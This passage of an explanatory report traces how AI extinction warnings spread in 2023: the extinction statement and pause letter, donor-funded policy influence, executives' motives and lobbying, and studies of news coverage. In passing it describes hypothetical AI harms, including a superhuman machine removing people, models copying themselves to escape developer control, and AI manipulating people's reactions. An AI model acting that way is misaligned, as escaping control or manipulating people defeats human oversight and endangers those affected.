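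Some members of the community had influence inside the companies. OpenAI gave a board seat to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, when it accepted the 2017 grant. From 2015, AI company leaders also recruited at effective altruism conferences, and Landau-Taylor believes the community supplied a substantial fraction of the companies' best researchers. When a statement about extinction began to circulate in 2023, some recipients at these companies would already have known the argument.

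### How the extinction statement came about

The Center for AI Safety was about a year old when it released the extinction statement. Krueger told parliament that he had initiated the statement.

The organisers chose the word "extinction" deliberately. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that using "existential risk" instead would have produced a "Rorschach-test type of statement", which people would interpret differently. Heaven reported in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that the organisers wanted to make clear they did not mean damage to the economy. Hendrycks added that many of them were also worried about risks other than extinction.

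The 22-word statement also contained no policy proposals. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he added that people might object to small details in a longer text. People who disagreed about how AI could kill everyone, or about what governments should do, could still sign the short statement.

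The organisers began with Hinton and a few other prominent experts, then used their names to attract more. In late May, Max Tegmark, who led the Future of Life Institute, emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The institute was helping the Center for AI Safety find signatories, and Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks".

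Brena had signed the pause letter because he worried about job losses and companies taking people's data without consent, but he declined to sign the extinction statement. He told Brownell that he thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science, and that he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. Nobody knows how many others refused, because only those who signed were listed.

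The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. By Roose's count, more than 350 people had signed when it released the statement on 30 May. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, posted the same day on a forum for effective altruists, the organisers wrote that they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme.

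The White House offers a small example of this shift. That spring, a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) reports that she could not suppress her laughter. When a reporter later asked about the extinction statement, she answered that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #14* that "no one laughed."

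The Center for AI Safety went further in its review of the year, writing that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. Its main evidence was that leaders had responded to the statement or quoted it. The president of the European Commission, for example, read it out in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. These responses show that politicians could now discuss extinction without embarrassment, but not that the statement led them to change any policy. The center also used the review to ask for donations, which gave it a reason to emphasize its success.

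A signature was not always a firm endorsement either. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who had signed, explained his view of the risk at more length two days after the release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He wrote, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements" (Schneier, 2023).

### How the pause letter differed

Tegmark had also organised the pause letter two months earlier. Bengio helped find signatories and approached Richard Sutton, another Canadian AI pioneer, who refused. No one asked Sutton to sign the extinction statement, and he assumed the organisers already knew his answer.

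The release of the pause letter was much less orderly. The Future of Life Institute had shared the text under embargo, but someone posted it on social media early, and pranksters added false names before the institute was ready. The institute then improved its checks. Anyone could sign online, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists a final count of 31,810 signatures, roughly 90 times as many as the extinction statement had on its first day. Few signatures came from the leading AI companies.

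Unlike the extinction statement, the pause letter made many policy proposals. Fortune reported that, besides the pause, it called for watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm caused by AI, more public money for safety research and new regulators. The institute followed it with a report of recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies.

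The institute later wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The rise in searches that spring is consistent with this claim, but GPT-4, released two weeks before the letter, could equally have caused the rise.

### The argument over funded influence

In the autumn of 2023, critics began to investigate how the community spent its money. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Horizon fellows worked for the three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority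 Leader Chuck Schumer, and for Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows and their allies would draw lawmakers away from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and towards licensing, which only a few large companies could afford.

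Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no particular policy goals and did not select people for their beliefs about AI. In a document from August 2022, however, the fellowship invited applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised not to expect any particular worldview. One of the fellows in Politico's account worked mainly on biotechnology.

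Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated them. Levine also argued that strict rules for frontier AI would burden OpenAI and Anthropic the most and so help smaller rivals, a claim many AI experts disputed.

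Politico's clearest example of lobbying involves Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND rather than a Horizon fellow. On 19 April 2023 he emailed several people in a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not final and denied that Open Philanthropy's grants had influenced its recommendations. Four weeks after the email, Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to the Senate, and Blumenthal and Hawley later included it in their own framework. Alstott's plan may have contributed to this, but the senators had also heard the idea from Altman.

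Brownell, writing for the Canadian news site The Logic, described the open letters of 2023 as part of a "coordinated and well-funded" global effort. Sutton complained to her of "a concerted effort in a very deliberate way to change the Overton window". The organisers had themselves announced that aim on the day of the release, and Tegmark's email shows two nonprofits working together. The dispute is over whether such coordination is sinister or normal campaigning.

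Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who saw Roose's Sydney article as the turning point of 2023, has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her estimate, they have spent more than $1 billion in total. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) quotes her describing the movement as "a top down one."

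In October 2023, campaigners held rallies in several cities to demand a ban on superintelligent AI. The speakers in Ottawa included the head of a Canadian AI safety group who had received two grants, totaling $104,000, from an effective altruism fund the year before. But only about 20 people came to the Ottawa rally, which suggests that the donors had not created a mass movement.

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to make the much broader claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money" were to blame for Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

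The history of American opinion contradicts Sacks. In 1987, long before any of these donors took an interest in AI, almost twice as many Americans expected it to do more harm than good as expected it to do more good than harm. The poll he cited also cannot show what caused the gap between American and Chinese opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and unemployment, which are not the fears the donors paid to spread.

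Open Philanthropy answered that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. It said its grants supported nonpartisan work on managing those risks.

Opponents of regulation had money behind them too. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, and AI companies can spend their own money on lobbying. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices needed their own experts partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a critic of Open Philanthropy, compared its network to the one that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had built in Washington. Most positions on AI policy have rich backers, so having one isn't enough to discredit an argument.

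### What the groundwork can explain

Money and organisation do not explain the timing of the surge well. The donors had been funding this work for years, but by early 2022 the share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction had hardly changed. That summer, the philosopher William MacAskill published a bestselling book about protecting future generations and gave many interviews about it. A sceptical column in Fast Company Middle East suggests that the book was marketable because of the danger of extinction from AI. Even so, few people were searching the internet for AI alignment when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

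This comparison is a little unfair to the donors because most of the grants paid for technical research, think tanks and training, not public persuasion. The grants may also have slowly raised public concern, since worry about AI's threat to human existence grew between Monmouth's polls of 2015 and January 2023. But the donors spent nothing in early 2023 that could explain a jump in searches within weeks.

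Congress seems to have been no better prepared. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal took Sam Altman's old warning about human survival to be about jobs. A Horizon fellow was working in Blumenthal's office by October. If the fellow was already there in May, Blumenthal had not yet absorbed the safety community's concern about extinction.

The groundwork was therefore a precondition, and its clearest effect was to let the community act quickly. The pause letter was dated only eight days after the release of GPT-4. An organisation that still had to find its first famous supporters, or work out what it wanted from governments, could hardly have moved so fast. Alstott's licensing plan was also circulating before most politicians had asked for one.

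Landau-Taylor suggests that the community also helped cause the trigger, the release of ChatGPT. In his account, the community's claims about the power of future AI inspired OpenAI's founders. This would make the groundwork more important, though not in a way the donors intended.

The AI safety community's organisation may also help explain why the alarm was about extinction. Researchers had studied bias, surveillance and misinformation for years, and could point to people AI had already harmed. But civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, were only slowly building a comparable network in Washington, where they held a briefing in late September 2023. Raji, who shared these groups' priorities, thought the effective altruists were "much more coordinated".

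Still, the community did not always put extinction first. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter that also covered propaganda and lost jobs, and tens of thousands of people signed it. A narrower message about extinction came in May, after Hendrycks and his colleagues decided that a vaguer phrase would let readers imagine something less severe.

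## Why company leaders warned about their own products

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and kept building the technology it warned about. Companies more often play down the dangers of what they sell, so many people suspected a hidden motive.

There are four common explanations for these warnings. The simplest is that the executives sincerely believed AI might cause a catastrophe. The second is that the warnings were advertising, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. The third is that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination. The fourth is regulatory capture, in which the executives wanted rules, such as licences, that their own companies could afford but smaller competitors could not.

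Each explanation leads to different expectations about who would give warnings, when, and how their companies would respond to proposed rules.

| Explanation | Who warns | When | Response to proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | People with a record of worrying about AI, inside and outside the companies | Before they have products, and whether or not it helps sales | Accept costly rules that reduce the danger |
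| Advertising | Any company that wants its AI to seem powerful | Around product launches and fundraising | Oppose binding rules of any kind |
| Distraction | Companies facing complaints about existing products | When those complaints grow | Welcome rules for future AI, resist rules for current products |
| Regulatory capture | Market leaders | Once they are ahead and governments are ready to act | Support rules that burden rivals more than themselves |

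Two of these explanations fit Meta poorly. It had as much reason as OpenAI to make its AI sound powerful, and critics had complained about its existing products for years, yet none of its leaders signed the extinction statement. Regulatory capture fits better, because Meta released models for others to build on, and a licensing system might have prevented those releases. Sincere belief also fits, since Meta's Yann LeCun thought the danger was negligible.

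The launch of ChatGPT is also some evidence against the idea that the warnings were advertising. OpenAI's announcement did not mention catastrophe, although the launch was the company's best chance to impress the public.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

Altman wrote two blog posts about the danger in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he argued that a superhuman machine would not need to be evil to kill everyone. It might remove people to get resources they were using, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought superhuman machines were "probably still somewhat far away".

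Altman already had some commercial interest in the subject as the head of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes a June 2015 interview in which he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He also said he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research. He was presumably half joking about the end of the world, but he clearly saw no contradiction between fearing AI and making money from it.

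The evidence about Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, goes back further but is weaker. On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Eliezer Yudkowsky and three others, according to MIRI's summary (2014). The blogger Scott Alexander cites this meeting as evidence that AI company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies.

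Amodei was one of the sceptics at that meeting. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once it becomes powerful enough, fills the world with smiley faces instead. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that understood people well enough to make them smile would be unlikely to have such a crude goal. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make mistakes that stopped them from working. But he did worry about an AI that included people's reactions in its plans, and he looked for designs that would make such manipulation less likely (MIRI, 2014).

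The group also discussed the theory that nobody would take the problem seriously until a "watershed moment" when people agreed that AI was imminent. Amodei said he had offered that theory himself. It was a fairly good forecast of when people would start to worry, as they did in 2023, but he had not said that AI would probably kill them. The transcript shows that Amodei was interested in the risk long before he could profit from it, but not that he was already giving the warnings he gave later.

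By 2017 Amodei was leading safety work at OpenAI. He argued in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that the most valuable safety research also helped solve present problems. That year he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. He made these remarks in private conversations and specialist interviews, and they could hardly have been marketing because OpenAI had no chatbot to sell.

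### Altman's licensing plan

At the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain capability level and could revoke those licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would check whether each company met the standards. Altman also testified that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

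Altman had proposed much of this plan eight years earlier. The second of his 2015 posts, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, called for a new government agency, regular demonstrations of each company's capabilities to regulators, and outside code reviews. It also suggested requiring developers to take extra precautions once their systems passed "a certain checkpoint". Altman thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts, along with two other people from the 2013 meeting, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser.

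He therefore did not come up with the plan in order to protect ChatGPT from competitors. But in the same post he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He had no leading AI company to protect in 2015, but by 2023 he ran one, and a licensing system could easily have favoured it even if he still believed everything he had written.

At the hearing, Altman said that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. A threshold based on capability would have spared them at first, but it would also have made it harder for any of them to catch up. The other corporate witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to rely on existing regulators, so large technology companies were not united behind the plan.

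Lazar and colleagues distrusted people who wanted to profit from bringing fire to humanity and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They argued that if the executives thought current AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Shutting down is a good test of sincerity only if the executives thought the danger was close. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories thought it was some way off. Someone who believes that can consistently warn about AI while continuing to build it.

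### What the companies did when rules arrived

The European Union was already writing a law, the AI Act, when Altman testified to the Senate. It placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and some European lawmakers wanted to include general-purpose models. In June 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied against this in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Eight days after testifying, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

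OpenAI resisted rules for a product it already had while its chief executive proposed rules for more powerful ones, as the distraction explanation predicts. Regulatory capture would also explain why the company wanted to shape the European law rather than stop it. But the duties in that law had little to do with extinction. An executive sincerely worried about superhuman machines could think those duties were badly designed, or want the company to survive long enough to build such machines safely.

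The California bill SB 1047 was a better test because it dealt with catastrophic risk. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes it as basic documentation and review requirements for the largest companies, covering a very narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024. The institute points out that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety measure "in just fifteen months".

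OpenAI said it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate these risks. Altman had asked Congress for a national agency, but Congress had not created one, so waiting for federal regulation meant having no binding rule. The company's opposition counts against the idea that its leaders wanted to reduce the risk no matter what they had to give up. It is also consistent with regulatory capture, because a bill that covered only the largest developers would have burdened OpenAI without keeping out small competitors.

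Anthropic also opposed SB 1047 at first. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this." Eight Democratic members of Congress worried that the bill would harm innovation, and Newsom vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

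The two companies' records therefore differ, although both had warned about extinction. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) called the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Amodei did, however, want outside evaluators to have much the same access to AI companies as employees have, and wanted the American government to regulate the industry. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) renewed the charge of regulatory capture that month, arguing that the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it.

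A company can sincerely support one rule and oppose another because it costs too much. So far, the executives who warned about AI have been most willing to accept rules that would also bind their competitors, or that require little more than their companies already do. This is evidence against the idea that they would accept any sacrifice, but it does not show that they disbelieved their warnings.

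### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

An essay in the science magazine Undark gives reasons why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One is that warning about a hypothetical threat is much easier for a company than dealing with the harm its products already do. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made a related argument, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people should assess existential risks, quotes and disputes the editorial.

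Part of the distraction claim is about what executives intended, which is hard to test. The other part is that stories about extinction make people less worried about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this second part in three experiments in 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for their first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the stories would differ in content but not in tone. Some participants read five stories about existential risks from AI. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then judged what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely various outcomes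 were and how much they would matter.

The stories about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not seem to distract people from AI's immediate harms, since ratings of those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third.

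One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, which is needed because running many tests produces some apparent effects by chance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance.

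These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation. They do not measure the effect of months of coverage, and by 2024 even the control group had probably seen many such headlines. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The lasting rise in Google searches for AI ethics and bias in 2023 is further evidence that talk of long-term risks did not distract people from present ones.

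A person can worry about two things at once, but institutions may respond differently because ministers have limited staff and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

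The AI Now Institute argues that concern about existential risk often overshadowed present harms in policy debates and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws against AI companies. The best evidence would be a regulation or investigation that officials dropped because they had turned their attention to extinction, but the institute's account is more general. One of its own examples also shows that officials could still give present harms a prominent place. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about people already hurt by faulty and discriminatory AI.

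### How far sincerity settles the matter

Alexander rejects the advertising, distraction and capture explanations outright. His first argument is that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, including many academics who answered surveys of AI researchers. Some people have also spoken out against their own financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him shares worth $2 million. LeCun, by contrast, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried.

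This argument is strong against the claim that the industry made up the danger, because the warnings existed before the companies did and people have repeated them even when they stood to lose money by doing so. It is weaker as a defence of the executives, because other people's sincerity doesn't show that the executives were sincere. An executive could repeat a warning that independent scientists believed and still choose its timing, and the rules to ask for, to suit the company.

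Alexander also thinks the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as strategies. He has a point, since a company that tells governments its product might kill everyone invites them to restrict it. OpenAI had to fight SB 1047 only a year after its chief executive asked for regulation. But companies sometimes choose bad strategies, and in 2023 nobody could be sure how governments would respond. The warnings might also have helped the companies even if nobody planned it.

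The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler criticism, which allows that the executives may be sincere. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued in October 2026 that technology companies had promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this view, the belief that AI is uniquely dangerous flatters the people who build it, and journalists accept their warnings because they assume the builders know best. But Ball overstates the industry's role in creating the story, since his own examples of earlier warnings include Bostrom and Hawking, who did not run AI companies.

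Sincere fear of AI can be a reason to build it faster. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay by the Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin, describes a plan in which responsible companies build powerful AI as quickly as possible, then use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safe. Buterin reports that Scott Alexander wants to keep this option open. The plan rests on the belief that "we are the good guys", and Buterin says that in practice it is much the same as openly trying to dominate the field. An executive who thinks this way can act on both ambition and fear, because raising money, beating competitors and lobbying for favourable rules all seem like ways to protect humanity.

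Motives also varied within each company. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* article about Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembered it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" A public warning from such a company might come from one colleague's fear and also help another colleague's business plan.

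Critics of the warnings can have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders who oppose regulation have promoted the idea that safety warnings are a ploy by large technology companies. If that is right, companies on both sides of the debate have an interest in whether people believe the warnings.

### What their position added

Whatever the executives' motives, they could reach people whom most worried researchers could not. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met the British prime minister in Downing Street a few days before the extinction statement came out. Governments also needed the companies' help to examine models that few outsiders understood. The AI Now Institute complains that the official safety work that followed was mostly voluntary and led by industry, with Anthropic among the companies that helped set standards. Sincere warnings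 could have led to this result as easily as cynical ones.

Executives' warnings also made better headlines. A warning from someone who sells AI may be weaker evidence than one from an independent scientist, but it is more surprising, and journalists look for surprise. In its headline about the extinction statement, the *New York Times* attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders", not to Hinton and Bengio.

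The warning that Senator Blumenthal quoted to Altman at the hearing came from the first of the 2015 blog posts. Altman was known mainly as an investor when he wrote it, but by the time of the hearing he ran the company that made ChatGPT.

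## How news media covered extinction risk

Most people heard scientists' and executives' warnings about extinction through journalists. Reporters choose stories partly by what media researchers call news values, which include danger, conflict, famous people and recency. The warnings of spring 2023 had all of these, so another explanation for the surge in attention is that journalists treated AI as they treat many frightening subjects.

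### From one warning to many stories

The pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* both came out on 29 March 2023. The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised them at a White House press briefing. The transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), shows that his turn came after questions about immigration, a school shooting in Nashville and whether President Biden would attend a baseball game. Doocy asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre answered that a "comprehensive process" was under way. She laughed at his follow-up question about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die.

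Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported on its own reporter's question and quoted Yudkowsky at greater length. Two days after the briefing, Asher (2023) covered the question and the laughter for Britain's *Independent* in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. Jean-Pierre had announced nothing, but people who had missed Yudkowsky's article could now read its most alarming sentence in both reports.

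Media researchers have found the same pattern with other subjects. In *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, Vasterman (2018) explains that after a striking event, editors become more willing to publish related stories. One study he describes tested this with earthquakes and traffic accidents, which happen regardless of news coverage. After a major one, journalists reported similar events much more often and published more comment from experts and interest groups. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on British coverage of existential risk from AI, Horváthová (2025) found in a small pilot study that a single event could dominate the headlines for months.

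That test is harder to run on warnings about AI because news coverage may prompt more warnings, whereas it cannot cause earthquakes. A scientist may decide to speak out because a colleague has just made headlines. Some of the extra articles in May 2023 reflect extra warnings, which earlier articles may have encouraged.

Journalists also follow each other. Vasterman describes a computer simulation in which waves of news arose mainly because reporters adapted to what others were covering. Waves could start without organisations promoting an issue, but such organisations made them longer and more frequent. Another study in his book, based on interviews with journalists after the 2016 Brussels terrorist attacks, found that they imitated other newsrooms more when they were unsure what to do. Most reporters in 2023 could not judge for themselves whether AI might kill everyone, so they had good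 reason to look at what their competitors were publishing.

Open letters suited these habits. A letter has a date, famous names and a sentence to quote, whereas AI improves gradually, so reporters have no particular day to write about it. When Goudarzi (2023) covered the extinction statement for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine best known for its work on nuclear weapons, she called it "yet another warning". Her first paragraph named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, and her second mentioned the earlier pause letter.

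Critics of the statement gave journalists a conflict to cover. Goudarzi cited Emily Bender's complaint that the industry was distracting people from its own conduct. A week later, Columbia Journalism Review interviewed the editor of the *Bulletin* about his magazine's coverage of the statement (*Q&A*, 2023). The introduction argued that experts' disagreement over whether AI threatened human existence seemed to make it an existential question, and that journalists might have to get used to covering it as one. By that reasoning, anyone who publicly rejected the warning helped keep it in the news.

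News outlets also faced commercial pressures. A Columbia Journalism Review study of ChatGPT coverage quoted the technology reporter Paris Martineau, who blamed breathless stories on lost advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for web traffic. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, suspected that ChatGPT also got so much attention because it had direct implications for journalism. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the writer Matthew Hutson, who observed that people are naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news. These pressures favour alarming stories in general, including those about lost jobs or cheating students, so they do not by themselves explain the interest in extinction.

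### Danger in 5,846 articles

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) measured how much more alarming the coverage became. The study used 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India. It covered equal periods before and after the release of ChatGPT, and the monthly average rose from 132 articles in the first to 842 in the second.

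A computer program then labelled the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI. The verb "warn", for example, indicates a warning, which involves a speaker and a topic. Linguists call such a situation a semantic frame, which is much narrower than the frame, or angle, of a news story. Warnings tripled as a share of all labelled situations, and references to people in charge, such as executives and politicians, rose by about 70 percent. The share of articles with at least one expression of danger rose less, from 38 to 45 percent.

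A sentence about danger may not present AI as the source, since it might describe AI that protects people from fraud. Two people therefore read 200 such sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. Working separately, they judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 and 31 percent of the earlier sentences, and in 64 and 67.5 percent of the later ones.

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change largely to specific kinds of misuse, such as fraud and exam cheating, and secondarily to vague threats. In their detailed counts, however, vague threats account for more of the change than specific misuse does. The table shows how many of the 200 sentences from each period fell into each category.

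| Danger from AI | Reader 1, before | Reader 1, after | Reader 2, before | Reader 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or broad | 26 | 56 | 32 | 61 |
| Existential, including extinction | 23 | 33 | 21 | 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| Jobs | 6 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **70** | **128** | **62** | **135** |

The press had mostly become more likely to mention "AI risks" without saying what they were. Unspecified dangers account for 30 of the 58 extra sentences in the first reader's count and 29 of the 73 in the second's. Existential dangers added 10 and 14, slightly more than crime and cheating, which added 8 and 12. When the danger was left unspecified, audiences could imagine whatever they feared most. The organisers of the extinction statement had tried to avoid this ambiguity.

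Extinction was therefore a minor part of the shift. Existential dangers fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous. Readers still came across them far more often because coverage grew so much. Expressions of danger in the whole collection rose from 861 to 8,146. If the sampled sentences are typical, mentions of existential danger became roughly 15 times as common, though the samples are too small for a precise figure.

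The study leaves out paywalled newspapers, including the *New York Times*, where some of the most influential stories appeared. It also ends on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that event. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 percent. This is surprising because most arguments about extinction concern systems at least that capable.

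### Alarming headlines, industry sources

*'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 into themes. The largest group, 37 percent, warned of "impending danger". Another 26 percent explained the technology or announced a new feature, and 13 percent described something useful it could do. The "impending danger" category was broad enough to include both a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one in the *Independent* about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation".

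The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 133 in February, the month Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, so British newsrooms were already covering AI heavily when the pause letter was published in March. The number reached 195 in May.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) found less negative coverage than the British study did, based on 1,682 headlines in ten European and American newspapers. Negative headlines became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but positive ones still outnumbered them. The difference between the studies is probably due partly to method, since Sanguinetti and Palomo used software to judge the emotion in each headline. They admit that this is unreliable, and give the example of a headline about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women, which even a person would find hard to classify.

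Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety", which rises with headline features such as presenting AI as acting on its own or using clickbait techniques. After ChatGPT came out, the index rose by 61 percent in the regional newspapers but fell by 7 percent in the national ones. It rose in all three newspapers whose coverage of AI grew fastest. Sanguinetti and Palomo think that newsrooms new to the subject were less prepared to cover it calmly, although the index also rose sharply, from a very low starting point, in one Spanish regional paper with long experience of AI.

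Research from before the AI boom found that the press was friendly to the industry. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes a 2018 study which found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and mostly about economics. Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, accepts that some reporting is sensational but thinks uncritical reporting is the more general problem.

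Both friendly and frightening coverage can come from reporters taking companies at their word. Such reporters will write excited stories when a company launches a product and alarming ones when chief executives sign a statement about extinction, and both kinds of story present the technology as enormously powerful. In 2023 the companies were producing both kinds of news, so reporters who relied on them could become more alarmed without becoming more critical.

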